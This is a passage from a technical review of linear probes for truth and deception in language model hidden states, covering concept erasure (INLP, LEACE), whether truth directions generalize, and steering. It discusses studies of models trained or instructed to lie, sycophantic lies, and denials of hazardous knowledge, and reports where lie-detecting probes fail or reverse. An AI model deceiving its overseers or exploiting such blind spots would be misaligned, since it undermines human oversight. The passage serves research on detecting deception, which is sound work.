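The vector u has length 1 and points along the frame direction. The dot product h · u measures how far h extends in that direction, and the formula subtracts that component from h. With u = e₂, the hidden state in the example becomes h′ = (t, 0), and the difference of means is again (2, 0), even on the unbalanced data.

The result depends on estimating u with truth held fixed. Researchers compare the frames separately among true and false statements, then average the two differences:

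d = ½[(μ_true,honest − μ_true,deceptive) + (μ_false,honest − μ_false,deceptive)], u = d/‖d‖

Here d is (0, 4), so u is e₂. Subtracting the deceptive average from the honest one would give (1.6, 4), which contains some of the truth signal. Projecting out that vector would do almost the same damage as subtracting the raw frame averages. Lu used a similar design to estimate separate directions for correctness and for the model's own verdict.

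Running the same list of statements through both frames also holds truth fixed, without the truth labels that balancing needs in every frame. About half the statements should still be true, for a reason involving the prescribed answer that is explained below.

In real hidden states, the frame direction may not be perpendicular to the truth direction. Suppose that it is (0.6, 0.8), so that h = t·e₁ + 2f·(0.6, 0.8). The truth vector e₁ has a component of 0.6 along the frame direction. Projection removes it and leaves

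(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

which has length 0.8. Projection therefore leaves the truth vector at 80% of its length. If noise of standard deviation 1 remains, the accuracy of the best linear probe is 79%, compared with 84% when the two directions are perpendicular.

### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

Projecting out the difference between two classes' average hidden states makes the averages equal. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal averages across all classes are necessary and sufficient for linear erasure. Linear erasure means that, for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, no linear predictor of the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

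The first half of the proof uses the fact that a convex function's average value is at least its value at the average. Replacing every hidden state with its class average therefore cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the class averages are the same, the predictor then gives every example the same score, so its original loss was at least as high as that of a constant guess.

The first step of logistic regression moves w along the difference between the class means. If that difference isn't zero, a small enough step lowers the loss, so some linear predictor does better than a constant one.

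The theorem is about expected loss and doesn't imply that every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose four honest-frame statements score 1, 1, 1 and −3 on some direction, and all deceptive-frame statements score 0. Both averages are zero, yet the honest-frame statement scores higher in three-quarters of the honest-deceptive pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. But a logistic regression fitted to these data would give every statement the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

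### Iterative nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes whatever direction a trained classifier uses, and repeats until classifiers fail:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the frame.
2. Project its weight vector out of every hidden state.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited hidden states, and repeat until accuracy is at chance.

One round of projection often isn't enough, because the direction a classifier uses to detect the frame can differ from the direction in which the frame moves the hidden states. With the tilted frame direction (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state is (t + 1.2f, 1.6f). LDA classifies the frame using only the second number, because the first also depends on truth. Projecting out the second number leaves t + 1.2f, which is positive for every honest-frame statement and negative for every deceptive-frame one, so the next classifier can still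 identify the frame perfectly. Projecting out that classifier's direction too leaves nothing of the hidden state.

| Edit | What remains | Truth vector | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) | t·(0.64, −0.48) | 80% of its length | Removed |
| INLP, one round | (t + 1.2f, 0) | Full length | Perfectly detectable |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | Removed | Removed |
| LEACE | (t, 0) | Full length | Removed |

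Belrose and colleagues saw the same problem when they used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from the hidden states of BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions.

The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many separate signals there are. For a label with two values, removing the single direction between the class averages is always enough to prevent linear classifiers from detecting the label on the data used for fitting. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, applied INLP to models that argued for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that many directions encode deception, because they had to remove about 20 directions from a 3B Qwen model, and nearly 100 from a 14B one,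 before classifiers stopped detecting the deceptive arguments.

### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the class averages while changing the hidden states as little as possible. The general formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

W whitens the hidden states, P keeps only the directions in which the whitened states vary with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from h. For k classes, this removes at most k − 1 directions.

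With two frames, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [v · (h − μ) / (v · d)] d, where v = Σ⁻¹d

Here d is the difference between the two frame averages, Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, and v is the LDA probe for the frame. LEACE uses v to estimate how much of the frame a hidden state contains, then moves the state back along d. Ordinary projection uses the same formula with d in place of v, which makes the estimate less accurate when other features also vary along d.

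For the tilted example with balanced data, d is (2.4, 3.2) and v points along (0, 1). The fraction in brackets is 1.6f/3.2 = f/2, so LEACE subtracts (1.2f, 1.6f) and leaves (t, 0). The average squared change is 4, compared with 4.36 for projection. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear edit, with or without an added constant, equalises the averages with a smaller average squared change.

The choice of removal method can make a large difference in practice. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-13B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.26 with a method based on ordinary projection. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.66. The edits were fitted one layer at a time because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive. A researcher who only wants a better truth probe can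 edit the saved hidden states at one layer without changing the model.

### When truth and frame go together

If every honest-frame statement is true and every deceptive-frame statement is false, then f equals t and the example becomes h = t·(1, 2). The truth difference and the frame difference are then the same vector, so removing the frame difference also removes the truth difference. No formula can avoid this, because the data don't show which part of the vector belongs to truth.

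Problems begin well before the overlap is complete. In the original data, 90% of honest-frame statements and 10% of deceptive-frame ones are true. Standard LEACE equalises the frame averages despite this difference, so it pushes honest-frame statements down by 1.6 relative to deceptive-frame ones with the same truth value (first table, fourth column). He and colleagues proved that when frame and truth value are correlated, no edit can equalise the overall frame averages, keep a linear truth signal and also equalise the frames among statements with the same truth value.

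Their solution keeps the last two conditions and drops the first. Within each class of the wanted label, their version of LEACE measures how the hidden states vary with the unwanted label, then removes the resulting one or two directions. The chest X-rays closely matched the example above, since 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC on new patients.

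| What the classifier detects | No edit | LEACE | LEACE with diagnosis held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| The same, linear probe or neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Standard LEACE harmed the diagnosis much more without hiding the tube noticeably better. It also made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without, whereas before they had been easier to detect in patients with a tube. The honest, true statements in the worked example move towards the cut-off in the same way.

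Holding the diagnosis fixed helped less when the two labels were weakly related. Among 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, nearly all the benefit came from the third that were most strongly associated. Like balancing, the method also needs enough examples of every combination of the two labels. Few patients had a tube but no collapsed lung, and the linear probe detected the tube best among patients without a collapsed lung.

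### When the false signal is the prescribed answer

Erasing the frame can't fix a probe that has learned the prescribed answer, which is the product of truth and frame. Add that product to the original example as a third number:

h = t·e₁ + 2f·e₂ + 3tf·e₃

If half the statements in each frame are true, tf averages zero in both frames. The frame averages then differ only along e₂, so mean subtraction, projection and LEACE all leave e₃ unchanged. For the same reason, about half the statements used to estimate the frame direction should be true. If 90% were true, the estimate would include part of e₃.

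A difference-of-means probe trained only on honest prompts learns (2, 0, 6). After e₂ is removed, it gives a true statement a score of 2 + 18 = 20 in the honest frame and 2 − 18 = −16 in the deceptive frame, so it still ranks true statements below false ones in the deceptive frame. Balanced training on both frames gives (2, 0, 0), because tf averages zero among true statements and among false ones.

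Researchers could instead erase the prescribed answer, using tf as the label. This works on balanced data, where the label is unrelated to truth. On honest prompts alone, tf equals t, so the edit would remove the truth signal. Erasing the prescribed answer therefore requires deceptive prompts with known truth labels, and a researcher who has those can already solve the problem by balancing the data.

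Projecting out a badly chosen direction can have little effect on a probe's results. In the ally and rival game, *The Truth Was Never Gone* removed the direction that distinguishes the two possible output tokens and then refitted the probes. AUROC stayed at 0.000 for a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, and went from 0.998 to 0.997 for a Llama-3.1-8B model instructed to deceive, whose probe had not reversed. The reversal in Gemma therefore didn't depend on that direction alone.

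### New data and nonlinear classifiers

LEACE's guarantee covers linear predictors on the data used to fit it. On new data, the class averages will differ somewhat because of sampling error. According to He and colleagues, the squared size of this difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. Truth datasets often have fewer statements than a hidden state has dimensions, so the difference may be large.

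Their tests on photographs of faces show both limits. After LEACE, a linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the erased attribute. On photographs of new people, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The nonlinear signal matters less for a linear truth probe, which can't use it directly. It does matter if the probe is a neural network or if the model continues processing the edited hidden states.

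An eraser fitted to one honest and one deceptive prompt may fail on new wordings, because the difference it removes may not match the difference between another pair of prompts. LEACE can remove more directions if each of several wordings is treated as a separate class, but this still does not guarantee erasure for wordings that were not used to fit it.

### Results for truth and deception probes

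There is little evidence on whether erasing a frame improves truth probes. The closest studies erase truth or deception itself. When Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of truth from Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC for that kind fell to about 0.5, while probes trained on other kinds still worked on the kinds they were trained on. This shows that LEACE can remove a chosen label from hidden states, but not that removing a frame helps a probe transfer.

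Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared ordinary logistic regression, INLP (again aimed at the deception label) and a probe restricted to the plane spanned by truth and polarity directions. They trained on 1,000 examples and tested on four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models. The table gives AUROC at a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

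| Kind of lie | Logistic regression | After INLP | Truth–polarity plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

INLP changed almost nothing, and neither method fixed the reversed rankings in the last two rows. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the deception signal is spread over many directions. The AUROC of 0.82 after INLP shows that the removal was incomplete, but INLP can fail to remove even a signal that lies along a single direction, as in the worked example. In Gemma-2-27B, INLP changed no AUROC by more than 0.01.

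### How to check an erasure

A convincing test would erase a frame and then measure truth detection in frames that played no part in the fitting. It needs the following checks:

1. **Separate the data.** Use different statements to fit the eraser, train the probes and test them, and keep some prompt wordings only for testing. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts that vary the phrasing, for instance by describing the model's identity, assigning it a role or giving it a direct instruction. With a set like this, researchers can hold out a whole style of prompt.
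2. **Check that the frame is no longer decodable.** Train a new classifier for the frame on the edited hidden states, separately among true and false statements, and test it on new ones. A single test on all statements can miss the problem in the first table, where the frame averages are equal but the frame is obvious among true statements. An AUROC slightly above 0.5 may be noise. He and colleagues estimated the noise by shuffling labels, and set the threshold for real leakage at 0.52 for the faces and 0.58 for the smaller X-ray dataset.
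3. **Check that truth is still decodable.** Train a new truth probe on the edited hidden states and report its AUROC in each frame. If it drops in every frame, the eraser has probably removed part of the truth signal.
4. **Test transfer to unseen frames.** Compare truth probes trained with and without the edit, using the same statements. Include a probe trained on balanced data without any edit, because erasure is only worth the trouble if it does better than balancing. An AUROC well below 0.5 in a deceptive frame suggests that the prescribed answer is still affecting the probe.
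5. **Remove random directions as a control.** Remove as many random directions as the eraser did, and repeat the truth and transfer tests. If the results change just as much, the effect isn't specific to the frame.

Removing a random direction can be too weak a control. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random direction contains on average about 0.02% of the variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the LDA direction separating sycophantic answers from others contained 0.1% of the variance in a Gemma model but 84.7% in a Llama model. Removing that direction from the Llama model would change the hidden states far more than removing a random one, whatever the direction represents. A fairer control removes a direction that is unrelated to the frame and whose share of the variance is as similar as possible.

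## One truth direction or many

Truth probes would be most useful on claims that nobody can check, but researchers can train them only on claims with known labels. The direction a probe learns therefore has to work outside its training data. Some researchers report that one direction separates true from false statements across many tasks, while others report that each task has its own direction.

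### Evidence for a general direction

Liu and colleagues first used LLaMA-2-7B-chat to reproduce a failure of probes to generalize across datasets. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

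They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the same eight datasets, which come from the other three tasks (short factual questions, summarisation and sentence completion). Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% when the model was asked directly. A difference-of-means probe on Mistral-7B reached 77%. Accuracy generally increased with the number of training tasks, which suggests that training on varied tasks helps a probe find a direction that transfers to new ones.

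The probes combined the outputs of selected attention heads and outperformed probes on the residual stream by at least 3 percentage points. Logistic regression did better when its training data included the test datasets, so a general probe still misses some information that a more specific one can use. In the sentence-completion datasets, the "correct" ending is the most plausible one, which is not quite the same as a true one.

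Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about six topics and tested them on other kinds of text. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements depended on the model:

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

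They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But their threshold, an AUROC just above 0.5, is barely better than chance, and they probed only one layer per model. The general direction overtakes the polarity-sensitive one at a certain depth, so some models may have failed because the chosen layer was too early.

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam and trivia questions, and to questions about a supplied passage. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, these probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. When the researchers kept only the trivia answers that a probe classified as true, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%. By these figures, the filtering removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the correct ones.

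### Evidence for separate directions

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine, using four models. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but they were generally only slightly higher than those of a simple measure of the model's confidence, based on its output scores for the answer tokens. This makes them weak evidence for a general direction. The larger improvements were mostly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific truth signals.

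Their scoring makes transfer look better than it was. They replaced every AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value, to count reversed directions as transfer. A probe that ranks 70% of pairs backwards scores 0.7, and chance results of 0.45 and 0.55 both count as 0.55. However, two different signals can have the same AUROC, so the comparison with confidence doesn't show that the probes detected only confidence.

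Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested three models on seven question sets and labelled the models' own answers as correct or incorrect. Probes transferred between three sets of general factual questions, but transferred poorly between those sets and the ones on biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the most similar pair had a similarity above 0.7.

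They call directions with a cosine below 0.5 near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found smaller cosines between the directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA. None exceeded 0.31 in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

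Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which give most of the numbers in a hidden state a weight of zero. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights. This low overlap is weaker evidence for separate truth directions than it seems, because two probes can detect the same signal through different numbers. Sparse fitting tends to keep one of several correlated numbers and drop the rest.

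Their strongest evidence comes from leaving out one task at a time. Probes trained on the other six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Even the best combination of the six separate directions, fitted with labels from the seventh task, did worse than that probe. Replacing the linear probe with sixteen small neural networks did not help either.

This failure makes cut-offs unreliable in practice. The cut-offs were meant to let at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task pass as correct. With ordinary probes, 34% passed on average, and in the worst fifth of cases at least 69% did. A stricter calibration method reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

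The studies on each side differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | False examples in training | Training data per probe | Result on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Wrong options, altered text and answers written by other models | 41 datasets | About 70% accuracy |
| Bao and colleagues | False statements from templates | Simple statements on six topics | Transfer to logical combinations and questions |
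| Orgad and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | One dataset | Rarely better than the model's confidence |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | One or six question sets | Large losses except between similar tasks |

In these studies, probes nevertheless work best on data like their training data, can lose most of their accuracy on other datasets, and transfer better between similar tasks. A probe trained on many tasks also works reasonably well on those tasks. Even Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven question sets did only slightly worse than probes trained on each set separately.

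### How both results can come from the same hidden states

A simple model shows why failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction. Suppose that the hidden states in domain *i* are

h = t·(g + a_i) + noise

Here t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, g is a general truth direction, and a_i is a narrow one that applies only in domain *i*. Let g have length 1 and each a_i length 3. All of these directions are perpendicular to each other, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction.

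A difference-of-means probe trained on one domain points along g + a₁, where g is the truth direction shared by all domains and a₁ is specific to the training domain. The probe's AUROC is almost 1 in that domain but 0.67 in another, where a₁ contributes only noise. Probes from two domains have a cosine similarity of just 0.1. If researchers could isolate g, it would have an AUROC of 0.92 in every domain, even though the low AUROC and cosine similarity look like evidence for separate directions.

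Training on n domains gives g + (a₁ + … + a_n)/n. The narrow parts shrink relative to g, so transfer improves:

| Training domains | AUROC on a new domain | AUROC on the training domains | AUROC on the training domains if g is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

This fits the finding that more training tasks help, and it suggests that six may be too few. In the last column, there is no general direction, but a joint probe trained on six domains still has an AUROC of 0.96 on them because it adds up six narrow directions that don't interfere with one another. On a new domain it would be at chance. Success on every training domain is therefore weak evidence for a shared truth signal, and only tests on domains left out of training can establish one.

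### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist, with some working across all domains, some in a few and some in only one. To test this, they compared the five kinds of truth introduced earlier with two kinds of lying, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

The definitional, factual, logical and fictional sets each contain about 1,200 statements, such as "Peter Pan can fly". Gemini 3 Pro wrote true statements, then made false versions by inserting "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing collection.

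For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to establish its own answers. They then repeated each question with an invented expert's biography and stated which answer the expert preferred. If the model switched to that answer, which it did in 8.5% of cases, they counted it as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest response to the same question and biography, but with the expert preferring the model's original answer.

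In the expectation-inverted set, true and false statements follow the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user therefore expects false statements, so these count as honest and true ones count as lies.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind of truth or lying | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
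| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | Close to the best single probe |

The transfer between kinds of truth is the best evidence here for a shared signal, since definitions and facts are different domains. But the same model wrote four of the sets, and "not" appears more often in their false statements than in their true ones, so a probe could be partly detecting negation. The researchers acknowledge that model-written data may contain such false cues.

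The AUROC of 0.28 is not very surprising, because the expectation-inverted labels teach the probe to score false statements higher, so it should rank many ordinary statements backwards. The 0.55 in the other direction is more informative because it shows that the probes don't consistently follow either factual truth or the prescribed answer. A probe that followed factual truth in both settings would have an AUROC near 0 on the inverted set, and one that followed the prescribed answer would have an AUROC near 1.

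The researchers interpret the success of joint training as proof that a general direction exists and that the single-domain probes failed to find it. This is true in the sense that the joint probe's direction separates the labels in every domain. But the joint probe was trained on examples of both kinds of lying, so it may combine several narrow directions, as in the simple model above. It also can't be detecting factual truth, because to succeed it must score false statements above true ones on the inverted set and do the opposite on ordinary statements. Across at least those two settings, it follows the prescribed answer.

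### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Ying and colleagues also explain why probes with nearly perpendicular directions can transfer well. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Ordinary cosine similarity gives all of these directions equal weight, although a difference between two probes has little effect on their scores if the data barely vary there. The researchers instead weight the comparison by the covariance of the test data:

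cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A is the probe from the training domain, w_B is the probe from the test domain, and Σ is the covariance of all the test hidden states, true and false together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the ratio is the correlation between the two sets of scores.

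Suppose a hidden state has two independent numbers with variances 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they give largely opposite scores. The covariance-weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) = 0.83, because the second number varies so little that the first largely determines both scores.

Across pairs of datasets in the 70B model, covariance-weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of data, covariance-weighted similarity always explained more than 95% of the variation, while cosine similarity explained as little as 1%.

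The researchers leave the reason for such a close linear relationship to future work, but part of it follows from the formula. The test domain's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly, so its scores are close to a stand-in for the labels. A correlation r with those scores is then approximately a correlation with truth. If the first probe's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in two equally large groups, its AUROC is

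Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

This gives 0.50 for r = 0, 0.67 for r = 0.3, 0.79 for r = 0.5 and 0.97 for r = 0.8, so the value increases almost linearly with r.

The measure explains transfer but can't predict it for a domain without labels, because fitting w_B requires them. Anyone who has those labels can test the first probe directly.

Low cosine similarity between the truth directions for two tasks is poor evidence, on its own, that their truth signals are unrelated. Azizian and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.59 between ordinary cosine similarity and transfer, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the choice of measure. This weakens the geometric argument for separate directions, but a better measure of similarity doesn't remove the drops in AUROC when probes are transferred between tasks.

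### Isolating general and narrow directions

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection, described earlier, in two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the hidden states and repeat. This produces a set of perpendicular general directions. The researchers then do the same for smaller groups of domains, to remove what only some of them share.
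2. Train probes on each domain separately, using what remains. These directions should be specific to one domain.

The first general direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The next few also worked across domains. Most directions from the second stage were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

The number of directions removed is not the number of separate truth signals. A direction that works in only one dataset may represent a special kind of truth, or it may only correlate spuriously with that dataset's labels. The steering experiment in the next section provides some evidence on which is the case.

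To find directions shared by some domains but not all, the researchers tested transfer after the LEACE erasures described earlier, each of which removes linear information about one kind of truth. The retrained probes still worked on some of the other domains but dropped to chance on others, and which domains failed depended on the kind erased. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, most of the signal came from directions shared by three to six domains. The model assumes that the contributions of separate directions to AUROC add up, so its exact numbers are less reliable than the uneven pattern of losses.

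### How chat training changes the directions

Sycophantic lies may be hard to detect partly because of the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Ying and colleagues trained probes on every kind of truth except ethics and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but fell to 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probe directions for truth and sycophancy were also less similar in the chat models.

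The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't establish that, because chat training changes many other things too. In the Qwen models, the shift also depended on the probe's penalty. Chat training can account for only part of the failure, since an AUROC of 0.74 is not high either.

### Statements outside clean templates

Most of the evidence for a general direction comes from statements that people or other models wrote. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) made the test gradually more realistic, using Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network as the probe. The table gives the probe's average accuracy at layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7B, always on a topic or source left out of the probe's training data.

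| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original templates | Original templates | 83% |
| Original templates | Templates with plausible false answers | 74% |
| Templates with plausible false answers | The same kind | 77% |
| The model's own answers to trivia questions | The same kind | 59% |

The researchers chose plausible false answers to which the model assigned about the same probability as the correct ones, or a higher one. The probes lost some accuracy but stayed well above chance, so their accuracy did not depend only on how likely the wording was.

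These probes were also trained on the model's own answers, so their much lower accuracy on such answers isn't a failure to transfer from templates. How the questions were chosen may explain part of the gap. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. This makes the test stricter and arguably fairer, because a probe can normally score well by detecting which questions are hard. Here each question has both correct and incorrect answers, so its difficulty doesn't help predict which answers are correct.

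The probes also read the last token of each answer, although the signal is usually stronger at the exact answer token. The other model, OPT-6.7B, is also old and did no better. The result is therefore a reason to doubt high scores on templates, but it doesn't show that newer models lack a truth signal for their own answers.

A truth direction can also depend on what researchers count as "not true". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied statements that are neither true nor false in three domains: cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Some are Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's sentences with invented names, and others come from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean."

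They trained a multiple-instance probe (sAwMIL, described earlier) to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group, such as the invented statements, as true and retrained the probe on the same hidden states. A true statement counted as a retraction if the first probe classified it as true and the second did not. If the boundary between true and false were fragile, relabelling the invented statements should cause many retractions.

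The first version of the paper reported that relabelling invented statements changed up to 40% of judgements about word definitions, compared with at most 8.2% for relabelling fictional statements. The revised version covers 21 models and finds much smaller effects. The median share of retractions was below 2% for cities, 4% for medical treatments and 8% for definitions. Relabelling invented statements often caused at least as many retractions as relabelling fictional ones, but the differences were small and the order varied. The models' answers were much less stable than the boundary in their hidden states. When the researchers changed the prompt instead of the probe's labels, the models often retracted more than half of the true statements.

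The invented statements may not be entirely new to the models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that generates invented names from the letter patterns of real ones, then checks them against place-name databases, word lists and web searches. The paper treats these names as deliberately unfamiliar, but not as proven absent from the training data.

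In the work of Dies and colleagues, retractions were concentrated among ambiguous, technical or borderline claims. One example is the claim that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio, but not of the better-known city. Another is "A violin is a string", which is acceptable if "string" means a stringed instrument.

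## Whether the model uses the direction, and whether it shows belief

A probe with a high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it, since later layers might not depend on that information. Researchers test whether they do by changing hidden states during a forward pass and measuring the effect on the output.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the hidden state, giving h′ = h + αd. Ablation projects a direction out of the hidden state. This is the same operation used to remove a framing direction, but researchers apply it while the model is running, so later layers compute from the edited vector.

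Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction. A big enough push along almost any direction disturbs the output, so the result means little unless compared with pushes of similar size along control directions. Ablation tests whether the output depends on the direction. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the signal, but it may also hold a copy along other directions or rebuild it in a later layer. Removing a classifier's weight vector can also leave most of the signal in place, as the INLP example showed.

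### Turning false statements into true ones

Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models two statements about Spanish translations, each labeled true or false, then a third followed by "This statement is:". They added a probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement, in the layers identified in the patching experiment. Li and colleagues had already steered models with differences of means, but on data similar to their training data, whereas Marks and Tegmark used probes trained on other datasets.

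Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. PD⁺ is its value for true statements, PD⁻ its value for false ones, and PD*⁻ its value for false ones after the edit. The normalised indirect effect is

NIE = (PD*⁻ − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose PD⁺ is 0.6 and PD⁻ is −0.4. If the edit raises the value for false statements to 0.45, the NIE is 0.85/1 = 0.85, and the model treats them almost like true ones. With an NIE of 0.33, the value would be −0.07, and the model's output would still slightly favour FALSE. For the reverse test, the researchers subtract the direction from true statements and swap the roles of PD⁺ and PD⁻.

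| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
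| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13B model, difference of means had by far the larger effect, although the methods classified the translations about equally well. In the comparison sets, adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on translations but cut the NIE in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

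Part of the gap between the methods follows from how the researchers scaled the directions. They chose the length at which, by the probe's own score, adding the direction turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w and a difference of means δ, the added vector is therefore

θ = (w · δ / ‖w‖²) w

The vector θ is the component of δ along w. It equals δ for difference of means and is shorter for a probe pointing in any other direction. In the earlier example with a nuisance feature, δ was (2, 0) and the LDA direction was (2, −2), which gives θ = (1, −1). Adding θ moves a false statement only halfway to the true average and also changes the nuisance feature. Logistic regression can have the same problem, so its low NIE doesn't show that it detected the wrong information.

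The effect of the "likely" direction is harder to explain. The direction comes from text with no factual claims, and its probe classifies statements poorly, yet it had an NIE of 0.70 in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it worked because true translations are nearly always the more likely ones, but they leave open why the effect was so large. The translations therefore can't fully separate a direction for truth from one for likely wording. Negated translations could, because the correlation is reversed there, but the reported effects cover only affirmative ones. Until someone runs that test, the difference between the best truth direction's NIE of 0.85 and this control's 0.70 is a better measure of the effect specific to truth than the 0.85 alone.

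### Narrow directions help slightly and the general one hurts

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the general and narrow directions from their two-stage procedure. They used 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The measure was the change in

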